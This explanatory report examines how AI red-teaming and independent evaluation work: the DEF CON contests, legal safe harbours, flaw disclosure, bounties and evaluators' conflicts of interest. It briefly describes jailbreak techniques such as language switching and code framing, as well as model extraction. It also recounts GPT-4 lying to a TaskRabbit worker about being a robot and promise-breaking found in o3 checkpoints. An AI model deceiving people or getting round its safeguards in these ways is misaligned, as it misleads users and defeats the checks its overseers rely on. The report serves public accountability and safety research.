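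The public waited nearly eight months after the event for the results. During the contest, Fortune reported that the organisers would not publish them until about February 2024, and *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) covered their release on 3 April. There are innocent reasons for a delay like this. More than 17,000 conversations had to be analysed, and publishing an attack before the developer has dealt with it can help people misuse the chatbot. But the delay also made the results less useful to anyone choosing a chatbot. Anthropic, for example, had released its Claude 3 models a month earlier.

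ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports that analysts who reviewed 2,702 submissions by 2,244 contestants found the chatbots rather hard to trick into breaking their own rules, but easy to get to say things that weren't true. The second finding was unflattering to the companies, and a report meant only to reassure people would have played it down.

However, the companies helped produce the report. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* quotes the report's statement that its authors came from Humane Intelligence, Cohere and Google and did their analysis independently. The authors also sent the report to all the event's partners, including the companies, for review before publication. Two of the eight companies thus helped to write the assessment of their own products. This doesn't show that anyone softened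 the results, but it is hard to reconcile with the White House's word "independent".

Even the flattering finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because it came from visitors, many of them novices, who had less than an hour. That summer, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University got past the defences of advanced models by adding certain strings of text to their requests. An attacker with some technical skill and a few free weeks poses a different problem from a conference visitor. Someone who read only that thousands of hackers had found the chatbots hard to trick would be more reassured than they should be.

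### What participants and organisers said

Some participants suspected that the companies were there for the publicity. Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants for their 2025 report, including a community college student they call Zuri. She thought the event could shift power over AI and make its development fairer. But she also said that such events make companies look good for gathering community feedback while "on the inside, they're just harvesting data". She doubted that everyone who took part knew enough to consent to this. Amari, another student, was more enthusiastic and thought the system would get safer as more people tested it.

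Organisers mostly defended public events as a way to teach people about AI and to reach testers whom companies would miss. Luke, who worked to bring in community college students, said that their colleges deal with unusual local problems, such as those of loggers who are also metalworkers, and so can test uses that others wouldn't. Gavin, a cybersecurity practitioner, said that people who discover they can make a chatbot say anything may conclude that they shouldn't trust it. Gavin's point is a good answer to the charge that the contest inflated trust, at least for the people who attended. It doesn't answer Zuri's objection, because an event can educate a student and also supply a company with cheap data.

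The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, one of the two organisations behind Singh and colleagues' report, helped host the 2023 contest. It therefore had some interest in how the event was perceived, though the report presents Zuri's criticism at length.

Testers whom companies had hired as consultants complained instead that the companies rarely told them what had changed as a result of their work. One, called David, heard that his prompts might help to update the safety filters, but never learned whether they did. Will, a cybersecurity practitioner, called red-teaming "kind of a waste of time" when developers have no process for using the results. The companies' silence is weak evidence that testing changes nothing, because a tester whose findings led to a repair may hear no more about it than one whose findings were ignored. But because of that silence, many testers can't vouch for the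 companies when critics accuse them of ignoring the results.

Several practitioners were modest about what red-teaming can prove. Paras compared a clean result to a negative rapid test for Covid-19, and said that nobody uses a red team to prove a system safe, because that proof takes a separate stage of measurement. If the public believes that red-teaming does prove safety, the weak claim is right, but someone would have to ask the public to find out.

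### The contest of 2024 and the *Hackers' Almanack*

AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* called the 2023 contest "a taste of model testing" and asked participants in the next one for "real model evaluations". The 2024 contest was smaller, and CSET called it "less flashy". It tested one model, OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, rather than eight chatbots from well-known companies. Participants had to show that OLMo behaved differently from the description in its model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and limitations. For example, if the card gave a refusal rate of at least 95% for toxic questions about minorities, one bad answer wasn't enough, and a participant had to show statistically that the actual rate was lower.

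Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at CSET, won the prize for the best single submission. His first success was a conventional jailbreak. OLMo refused to explain how to carry out a terrorist attack with Botox, but complied when he wrote the request in Japanese and asked for the steps as a computer program, then for the answer in Korean. For his winning entry, he pretended to be a lawyer and asked about laws that don't exist, such as a Nevada "AI Sanitation Bill" that supposedly affected food trucks. OLMo summarised the imaginary bill and gave it a number. The judges liked his eight examples but wanted 20, so he wrote 12 more. As a result, the model card gained a warning that OLMo may accidentally give professional advice and is not a substitute for a qualified professional.

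A line in a model card is a small change, but it disproves the literal claim that testing changes nothing. It is weaker evidence about selectivity, because a nonprofit research institute has little to lose by admitting that its model makes up laws. A company selling a legal assistant would have had more reason to dispute the finding. Shea-Blymyer also warned that statistics such as a 95% refusal rate can mislead people about a model's safety.

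Almost 500 people took part, and the organisers paid 48 of them a total of $7,850, or about $164 each. The highest earner had never heard of model evaluations before the event. DEF CON published these figures in its first *Hackers' Almanack*, a report written with the University of Chicago. Its section on AI red-teaming is titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit". According to Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says*, the report came out in early February 2025, the week before political leaders and AI executives met in Paris.

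Cattell writes in the *Almanack* that ordinary evaluations test for known problems, while red-teaming searches for unknown ones. To recognise an unknown problem, a tester needs to know what the system is supposed to do, and the documentation is too fragmented to show this. He argues that better documentation wouldn't be enough, because people can put an AI model to so many uses that even the largest companies can't afford to test them all. A small team at a company, university or government agency will always miss some.

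He would rely on a permanent system for reporting flaws instead of a round of red-teaming before release. Anyone could submit a report, backed by statistics, and model cards would define what counts as a flaw. His precedent is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a catalogue of software flaws that dates from 1999. The aim would be to make any break "expensive and short lived" rather than to make AI systems unbreakable.

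Cattell organised both contests and wanted hackers to do more of this work, with bounties and better rules, though the title alone might suggest that he thinks testing is useless. He criticises policymakers who demand red-teaming before release and expect it to make AI secure. He says vendors respond by running assorted evaluations and reporting the results. The *Almanack* makes the weak claim in strong language, concluding that "a collection of great hacks has not resulted in systems being made secure".

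### The artists who tested Sora

Artists testing Sora, OpenAI's video generator, made the complaint about publicity more directly. On 26 November 2024, before Sora's public release, a group of them posted a tool on Hugging Face that let anyone use Sora. In an open letter, they said OpenAI had invited them to be early testers, red teamers and creative partners, but they had come to see the programme as "art washing", meant to persuade the world that Sora was good for artists. They said hundreds of people were finding bugs and giving feedback unpaid for a company valued at $150 billion, and a few would win the chance to have their films screened. OpenAI also had to approve every video before an artist could share it. The group said it objected to how OpenAI was running the programme, not to artists using AI.

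OpenAI shut down access within hours. A spokesperson replied that taking part was voluntary, "with no obligation to provide feedback or use the tool", and that artists had helped the company decide which features and safeguards to work on first. OpenAI released Sora to its paying customers on 9 December.

OpenAI's reply addresses the suggestion that it exploited the artists, since they were free to leave, but it does little to answer the complaint about publicity. If the artists didn't have to report anything, the programme was a fairly loose test, which makes it more plausible that publicity was a large part of its purpose. OpenAI could have strengthened its case by naming a safeguard that resulted from the artists' work.

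The approval rule is the best evidence for the artists' case, because OpenAI could use it to release the most attractive videos and hold back those that showed flaws, such as people with too many fingers. OpenAI may have had a good reason for the rule, such as stopping people from circulating realistic fakes before it had safeguards in place. One would need to see the videos it rejected to know how it used the rule.

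The letter came from some of the several hundred artists with access, and others may have been happy with the arrangement. It is also little evidence about other kinds of red-teaming. An artist's finished video can serve as an advertisement for Sora, but it is harder to advertise a chatbot with a biologist's report that it gave dangerous advice. Paying the artists would have met their objection about pay, but it would also have given them a financial conflict of interest.

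### Alarming findings as advertising

Other critics make the opposite accusation, that companies publicise the dangers of their products because a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. In February 2019, some researchers accused OpenAI of hype when it declined to release the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would misuse it, for instance to write fake news. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

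No report could disprove the claim that company-run testing mainly serves reputation if critics count both reassuring and alarming reports as publicity. A testable version has to be more specific. It might predict that companies prefer to publicise dangers that make a model look clever, such as planning a cyberattack, over failures that make it look stupid, such as describing a volcano that doesn't exist. It might also predict that the warnings do the company little harm, and that people with no commercial interest can't confirm them.

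The record on which dangers companies publicise is mixed. In March 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 described a test by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR (critics have since questioned METR's ties to the industry). GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When a TaskRabbit worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. The story was widely reported and made GPT-4 sound clever. But the same document said that the testers had found the model ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources on its own, and it discussed at some length the model's habit of making things up. OpenAI published these unimpressive results too, and much of the selective attention came from journalists and readers.

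GPT-2 fits the accusation fairly well, since OpenAI had no product that depended on releasing the model quickly and so gave up little by delaying it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fits badly. It set back OpenAI's own work and would be poor advertising, even if it did show what the models could do. The promise-breaking that Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in o3's training checkpoints would also be poor publicity.

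Outsiders can check an alarming finding about a model they can download. Warnings about unreleased models are the easiest to exaggerate, because readers have to trust the company or evaluators it has let in. A warning that helps to sell a product can still be true, and the way to find out is to test the model.

Companies could make this dispute easier to settle by saying, before testing starts, how much risk is acceptable, which is one of the questions Feffer and colleagues raise. Suppose a company named a result that would make it delay a model. If it got that result and released the model on schedule anyway, critics would have strong evidence that the testing was for show. They would find that much harder to argue if the company delayed the model and lost sales.

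## The case for testing without the companies' permission

Anyone who distrusts the companies' tests can test the products independently. A researcher with an ordinary customer account has no fee to lose and no nondisclosure agreement to obey, though the account's terms of service may forbid the test.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) made the founding case for protecting researchers who test without permission in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which asked AI companies to promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith. They called testing by invitation laudable, but they thought that a company has a conflict of interest when it picks its own testers. They quoted a statement by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and other civil society groups: "Companies cannot be allowed to assign and mark their own homework." More than 350 researchers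 and advocates signed an open letter asking companies for the same promise, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025).

### What seven developers' terms said

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. These policies generally prohibited jailbreaks, evading safety guardrails, and generating hate speech, misinformation or abusive images, which covers much of what a red team does. Anthropic's policy prohibited "adversarial testing" by name. Cohere allowed adversarial attacks if the tester reported any output that broke its rules.

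OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta already had safe harbours, but only for conventional security research, such as finding a way into other people's accounts. Anthropic and Meta also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, so a researcher who had embarrassed either company would have depended on that company's opinion of their motives.

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended. Midjourney did so most often. They withheld most details to protect the researchers and described only one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist who had shown that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended Southen repeatedly without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the suspensions soon cost Southen hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email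 addresses, which made it difficult to open new accounts. In its terms, the company warned that if customers knowingly infringed copyright and this cost Midjourney money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

This is thin evidence of a widespread problem. Southen is a co-author of the paper, the other cases are anonymous, and Longpre and colleagues say that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly. They give no example of an AI company suing a safety researcher. But deterrence is hard to detect, because someone who never starts a study can't be suspended for it. Longpre and colleagues also heard of researchers who chose milder attacks to stay out of trouble, or shared sensitive findings only with close contacts. Those choices would leave gaps in the published research even if no company ever sued.

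Some companies had programmes through which researchers could apply for access. Longpre and colleagues judged these programmes inadequate because they had few resources, often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected, and seemed to favour people with contacts at the company. A company could also use its programme to favour researchers who shared its values.

### A promise not to sue and a promise not to suspend

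Two American laws worry researchers most. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around the technical locks on copyrighted works. It is unclear how either law applies to a cleverly worded request to a chatbot.

Longpre and colleagues propose a legal safe harbour in which a company would declare good-faith research authorised and waive any of its terms that forbid it. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith. In return, researchers would test only the systems the company lists, stay away from other people's data, and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith,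 and researchers might have to justify their conduct in court.

No company can promise immunity from prosecution. In some places, generating certain images is a crime, even for research, so Longpre and colleagues want governments to provide guidance and, where appropriate, safe harbours of their own.

Researchers can lose their accounts even if nobody sues them, so the proposal also includes a technical safe harbour. A company could let universities or nonprofits vet researchers, give them access and take responsibility for any misuse. Or researchers could register their plans in advance and appeal if the company suspended them. For example, if a university group registered a study of online fraud and the company's filters flagged its requests for scam emails, staff could check the registration and leave the account open. They could still close it if the group started asking for malware.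 Ideally, an independent reviewer would hear any appeal, perhaps within 30 days.

One proposed check is whether the account belongs to a recognised academic or research institution, and Southen, an artist, might well have failed it.

### Which companies have changed their terms

OpenAI acted first, extending its safe harbour in January 2024 to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous. A year later, Stanford HAI said that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Its document shared several authors with the proposal and relied on the same review of seven companies, so it wasn't an independent check.

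Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the company disclosure policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of those that did not. However, many of these clauses may protect only conventional security work.

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other companies, launched standard wording to protect AI research. It covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards or draw out unintended behaviour, whether or not they count as security research. HackerOne says that a company should not decide alone what good faith means, and may not withdraw the protection retroactively. This provides much of the legal safe harbour proposed in 2024. HackerOne has a commercial interest in persuading researchers that bounties are safe to join, but the researchers benefit too.

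But each company has to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbour, whereas its older one for conventional security research is on by default in new programmes. Adopting the AI version does not expand the list of products researchers may test. HackerOne presents it as protection from legal action, so a researcher would want a separate assurance about account suspensions.

When the scheme launched, CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control of outside research. Neither company responded to CyberScoop's request for comment. By late 2026, OpenAI had widened its own safe harbour and other companies could adopt a standard text, but researchers had no industry-wide protection and still had to read each company's terms before testing.

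### The request to the Copyright Office

A change in the law would protect researchers whether or not the companies agreed. In 2023, Jonathan Weiss petitioned the US Copyright Office for an exemption from Section 1201 for research on bias in generative AI. The Office considers such requests every three years. Good-faith security research already had an exemption, which the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee urged the Office to extend to AI safety research.

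In October 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against the new exemption, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, rejected it. The Office accepted that the research was valuable but concluded that the obstacles researchers described came mostly from the companies' control over their own platforms, and that an exemption from Section 1201 would not remove them. A company can, for example, close an account without invoking copyright law. The refusal therefore strengthens the case for a technical safe harbour, though it left researchers uncertain whether a jailbreak could ever violate Section 1201. The next round of exemptions is due in 2027.

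Researchers have some protection from criminal charges, because the US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. Someone testing whether a chatbot gives racist advice, for instance, may not be doing security research. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports a similar warning from Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council. Geiger added that real examples of deterred research would help to win legal protection, but researchers have struggled to provide them.

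### From finding a flaw to warning everyone affected

A researcher who is free to test still has to decide whom to tell about any flaws. For ordinary software, the researcher usually reports a flaw privately, the company repairs it, and the researcher publishes after an agreed delay. If several companies' products share the flaw, a coordinating body such as CERT at Carnegie Mellon University can warn them all.

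AI researchers have no such routine. At the workshop Stanford HAI described, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said his own procedure was to write a paper and post it online. He said it was unclear whom to warn about a flaw in a model that other companies had built into their products. A company might also try a reported prompt once, get a harmless answer by chance and close the case.

Longpre and many of the same colleagues adapted the software procedure to AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They recommended a standard report form and rules of conduct for researchers, company programmes that accept reports of a wide range of flaws and include a safe harbour, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. A related proposal, coordinated flaw disclosure, adds a fuller description of how the model should behave and a procedure for settling disputes about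 whether something is a flaw. The organisers of the 2024 DEF CON contest tried this with an independent panel.

FLARE-AI, the 2026 reporting system, puts several of these ideas into one form:

1. The researcher answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the form blocks the report and explains which authorities to contact, because merely possessing the evidence may be a crime.
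2. The researcher identifies the system and, if willing, gives contact details. Later questions depend on the earlier answers. Only six fields are compulsory, although a thorough report can fill up to 30.
3. The researcher describes the flaw, whom it could harm and how to reproduce it. The form asks separately about the severity for individuals and for society, since a subtle falsehood may hardly matter to one person but do damage when millions hear it.
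4. The system produces a file that people and software can both read. The researcher can download it without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server.
5. The system suggests recipients, such as developers, security agencies and public databases of AI incidents. The researcher chooses among them, and it sends the report to each.

The academic who found that the same wording got chemical weapons advice from three companies' models could thus warn all three at once, though the companies are not obliged to reply.

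Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about the form's design, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found. Some terms confused them, and they wanted to be able to answer "unknown". The designers also changed the section title "policy violations" to "potential policy violations", because filling it in sounded like a confession. These sessions improved the form, but they can't show whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future research.

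### What a bounty pays for, and what the finder may say

A bounty offers a researcher both money and permission, within the company's limits. Piao and colleagues counted how often the disclosure policies they studied accepted or excluded particular AI flaws. Some of their results were:

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
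| Prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | 1 | 6 |

Companies most reliably accept reports of flaws that expose their own secrets or their customers' data, but most of the public AI incidents that Piao and colleagues examined involved harmful content. The companies have practical reasons for what they exclude. OpenAI wrote in its policy that some problems "cannot be fixed directly", and Meta's policy excluded results that nobody could reproduce consistently. Google argued that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That argument makes sense if the user gets a chatbot to swear, but much less if the chatbot produces instructions for a weapon.

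Google lists four kinds of prompt attack in its AI bounty and pays for three. It directs reports of harmful content to a different channel, so a researcher can still report a jailbreak but shouldn't expect a reward. Only 33 of the bounties that Piao and colleagues studied published their rewards for AI flaws. Twenty of them paid the same for AI flaws as for conventional flaws of equal severity, nine generally paid more and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than its top reward for a conventional one.

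Bounties that do pay for jailbreaks can impose much stricter secrecy. In August 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of the company's questions about biological and chemical dangers. Participants had to apply, and a nondisclosure agreement covered their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. Publishing a working prompt would be reckless, but an agreement that covers findings can also stop participants from saying that the safeguards failed, even if they don't explain how.

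Anthropic's general disclosure policy was milder, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic told researchers not to reveal even the existence of a flaw without notice from the company, but said it supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing. If the company is slow to respond, the policy could still block publication indefinitely. A fixed limit, such as the 90 days common in software, would prevent that.

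### Researchers who can't afford to test

A promise not to sue is little use to a tester who can't pay to run the model. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined 12 projects that evaluated AI in Africa between 2022 and 2025. They asked who designed each test and who controlled the computing power, money and model access it required. Most of the projects measured ordinary performance rather than attacking models, but red-teamers need the same resources.

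For the Uhura project, African researchers translated English tests of scientific knowledge and truthfulness into six African languages, then ran them on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers designed the test, but OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of the co-authors. The researchers could publish, but losing access would have stopped the work. Adan and colleagues rated the project partly independent. They gave no higher rating to any project in which Africans controlled only the design, partly because their definition of independence includes the ability to repeat a test.

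The access programmes of OpenAI and Anthropic support one project at a time, and researchers must reapply for each new one. Neither company discloses its programme's rules on what participants may publish. A South African team avoided relying on company support by using university computers, volunteers, and cloud services it paid for. The team remained highly independent on a small budget, but it was adapting models it could run itself. A team that wants to test a closed commercial model repeatedly has to keep paying for access or finding sponsors.

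International cooperation hasn't solved this. In a joint exercise in July 2025, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore's institute ran them and supplied the scoring methods. The AI models that graded the results disagreed with human reviewers 15% to 41% of the time, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan researchers were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili but had no control over the grading. National wealth doesn't fully explain this division of work, since Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada running the models either. The public records don't show whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles.

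Flaws can also go undiscovered when people are left out of testing. Outside researchers found in 2023 that translating a forbidden request into a less widely used language could get past GPT-4's safeguards. A company whose testers work mainly in English could easily miss this flaw. Adan and colleagues want participants in joint exercises to run the models themselves, lead part of the work and be free to publish. They also want funding that lasts several years, because a team that disbands after one project can't test the next model.

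### What outsiders miss, and how they differ from attackers

Supporters of working inside the companies object that researchers who test without permission start too late, because the company has already released the model. Longpre and colleagues focused on released products because these already have millions of users. Outsiders have found many kinds of jailbreak in them, and have shown that customers can remove a model's safeguards by training it further, in some cases perhaps without meaning to. Such findings can still lead to fixes, but they can't prevent harm that occurred earlier.

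Outsiders also struggle to explain what they see. If a chatbot refuses a request, they may not know whether the model declined or a separate filter blocked the question or the answer. The company may also change the model before anyone can repeat the test. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that rigorous work often requires deeper access, including to a version of the model that stays the same. They describe safe harbours as a precondition for better access, which leaves open how researchers would get that access.

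Skilled outsiders can sometimes learn more than a company intends to reveal. Carlini and others reconstructed one layer of each of two older OpenAI models by combining details that the public service returned with its answers. But the attack required specialist skill and recovered only a small part of each model, and many companies treat model extraction as a serious security flaw. Independent testers can contradict a company's claims about how its product behaves, but they can't check what it says about training, internal use or monitoring.

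Companies also worry that criminals will pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that their legal safe harbour depends on conduct, so anyone who misuses a flaw or breaks the disclosure rules loses the protection. They add that strict terms mostly discourage honest researchers, who then avoid studying weaknesses that criminals can still exploit. Making protection depend on conduct works well for lawsuits, because a court can examine what someone did afterwards.

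It works less well for suspensions. A company has to decide whether to block an account while the tests are still running, and a model's answer about a weapon could be dangerous as soon as someone receives it. Registration would help staff recognise a genuine study, but someone could steal a university's access key, and a registered researcher could have bad intentions. Longpre and colleagues themselves called for more evidence on these risks.

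A company could reduce the danger by limiting how far a test may go. Anthropic's policy, for example, limits researchers to what is "minimally required" to prove that a flaw exists. One demonstration may be enough for a hole in a website's security, but the rule is harder to apply to a model that fails only some of the time. The judges at DEF CON wanted 20 examples before they accepted that OLMo had a problem, and a company's filters could easily flag 20 attempts as an attack.

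## Whether money and personal ties bias the testers

A tie to an AI company, its staff or its shareholders can influence even an honest tester, because red-teaming leaves so much to judgement. Suppose a model gives partial instructions for a poison in three of forty attempts. The tester has to decide whether that counts as a failure, whether to spend another week on it, and whether to call it "serious" or "limited". A tester who would rather not upset the company can choose the more lenient answer each time and sincerely believe it.

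### Fees and free computing

A paid tester has a reason to want the next contract. Leonard Tang of Haize Labs, which worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Sherwood News that he and his co-founders started the firm partly because nobody could take the leading developers' word that their own models were the safest. He may well have meant it, but a firm that depends on developers' fees would risk losing business if it publicly questioned a client's safety claims.

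Fees can encourage testers to be lenient or to overreport, depending on why the company wants the test. A company that hires a red team to improve its product wants to hear about flaws, and a contractor who finds none may look like a waste of money, and so has a reason to pad the report with trivial findings. Leniency is more tempting when the company plans to publish the results as reassurance, and those are the results outsiders get to read.

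Gray Swan, another commercial tester, sells AI companies tests of their models. It also sells software that protects models from attack, and customers are more likely to buy the software if the attacks look alarming. One of its founders, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and soon became chair of the board's safety committee. Kolter has studied such attacks himself, as a co-author of the 2023 Carnegie Mellon jailbreak research. Still, a customer comparing OpenAI's models with a rival's would want to know about his board seat before relying on Gray Swan's results.

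METR refuses payment, and it prefaced its summary of a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 with a note that the agreement was unpaid (METR, 2026). But it does accept what it calls "significant free tokens" from AI companies, which charge for their models by the token, a unit of text. METR uses these tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so the gift supports more than tests of the donor's own model. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that tokens are the main thing these companies sell. He estimates that METR could make many millions of dollars by reselling them, though he is sure it never would.

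Free tokens probably bias a tester less than cash does. They don't go into anyone's salary, and an evaluator can hardly examine an unreleased model without using some. But an organisation that plans its research around free tokens would have to raise more money or do less work if a company stopped supplying them.

Testers can also earn money from a company's success without charging it for tests. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The evaluators it names include METR, the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic had announced a partnership to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to help clients use Claude. If Accenture found Claude unsafe, its consultants would find Claude harder to sell. Accenture is far too large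 to depend on Anthropic, so it may well meet Anthropic's condition. It would have more trouble meeting the standard in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which said that evaluators should do no other significant business with the company.

### Gifts from employees and shareholders

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, reports that Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations. In 2025 it received nothing from AI developers themselves, but 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of it came as unrestricted donations, which the donors did not tie to a particular project.

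An employee's gift differs from a company's because some employees presumably give out of worry about what their employer is building and want someone to examine it rigorously. But people who work at AI companies often hold much of their wealth in the company's shares, so a damaging report could cost the donor money. Even if nobody at Transluce thinks about share prices, staff who feel grateful to the people providing more than a third of the budget might hesitate slightly before embarrassing them.

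How much they would hesitate depends on how many people gave, which the percentages don't show. If the 32% came from one person, losing that donor would be a crisis, but if it came from two hundred, Transluce could risk upsetting several of them.

The same figures could also lead a reader at OpenAI to the opposite suspicion, that Transluce would be too hard on the company in its current work there. Transluce received more than five times as much money from employees of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, as from OpenAI's own employees.

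METR used to be open to gifts from company employees, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts stayed below half of its funding. It has since become stricter, and its *Why donate?* says that METR cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. The sentence does not mention former employees, who may still own shares.

People can also own part of an AI company without ever having worked there. METR's listed supporters include charitable foundations, the British government's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR also lists recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Having many supporters gives METR some protection, because it could survive losing any one of them. The newsletter article *Who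 Funds the Watchdogs* credits METR with deliberately moving away from the field's dominant funder, but argues that this "shifted the problem rather than solving it", since METR still needs the companies' permission to test unreleased models.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *ea as a moloch nobody chose* describes how this pattern of funding arose. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members concluded that AI safety was among the most important problems. Some of them joined AI companies, a few of which became enormously valuable. These employees grew rich and gave money to organisations the movement supported, including some that evaluate the donors' employers. Even if no donor wants to influence an evaluation, an evaluator that relies on these gifts will tend to receive more when AI companies' shares rise.

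### Investors shared with a rival

Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, studies the inner workings of AI models. In April 2025 it raised $50 million from investors that included Anthropic. Menlo Ventures, which led the round, is also a major investor in Anthropic. These investors could benefit if Goodfire embarrassed OpenAI, so the conflict would tend to make Goodfire too harsh.

This is probably less dangerous to the public than a tie to OpenAI would be. OpenAI would have every reason to check the work and complain if Goodfire exaggerated a flaw, but no reason to object if Goodfire were too lenient, and few others would have the access needed to notice.

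### Jobs, friends and spouses

Testers have plenty of chances to work for the companies they test. METR, a nonprofit, offers competitive salaries, but a company can also offer shares. A tester who hopes to work at a company one day may avoid making enemies there. People also move in the other direction. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. A former employee knows where to look for problems but may be judging the work of friends. One who left on bad terms might instead be biased against the company.

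Friendship can influence a tester in ways that money can't. If a trusted friend at the company promises to fix a weak safeguard next week, the tester may feel that the matter is settled and leave the weakness out of the report, even though they would have recorded it and waited if a stranger had made the same promise. The friend may well be telling the truth, but the report's readers don't have that friendship as a reason to trust the promise.

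METR says, in a statement quoted by Gyges, that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Curi reports that one such tie is a marriage, between a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in and Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Christiano also founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began.

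A spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. This answers the most serious version of the complaint, that the investigator was examining a company their spouse helped govern. The reply would be more complete if it said when Christiano and OpenAI began discussing the seat. Nothing in Curi's account suggests that the marriage changed the findings, which were alarming enough for Amodei to cite when he called for a slowdown.

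AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. This explains why the ties exist and why an evaluator without them might not be very good, but it doesn't help readers decide how far to trust a particular report. Curi also reported that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing groups were too close to the top companies.

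Outsiders can have conflicts of interest too. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations concentrate on performance and fail to measure, for example, how often models create vulnerabilities in software. He may be right, but Booz Allen sells evaluations to clients and would gain if buyers agreed with him.

### Gyges's case against METR

Gyges published his critique on 16 September 2026, four days after Amodei called for embedded evaluators. It contains both matters of record and his own inferences.

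| What Gyges documents | What he infers |
|---|---|
| METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and AI company employees | Under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to recuse itself |
| METR accepts free tokens from the companies it evaluates | METR is not financially independent of Anthropic |
| METR received $10 million from a programme at RAND that Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker, had funded | Coefficient probably gave RAND the money on the tacit understanding that METR would get it |
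| METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands | METR could not even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it |

Gyges's comparison with accountants is useful because accountants have had to decide which relationships are too close. He says that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict, and that the accounting firm's managers should have no such history with the client's managers. METR's statement about social ties is less detailed, so readers can't tell how many of its staff would fail this standard. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would be a fairly cheap way to find out.

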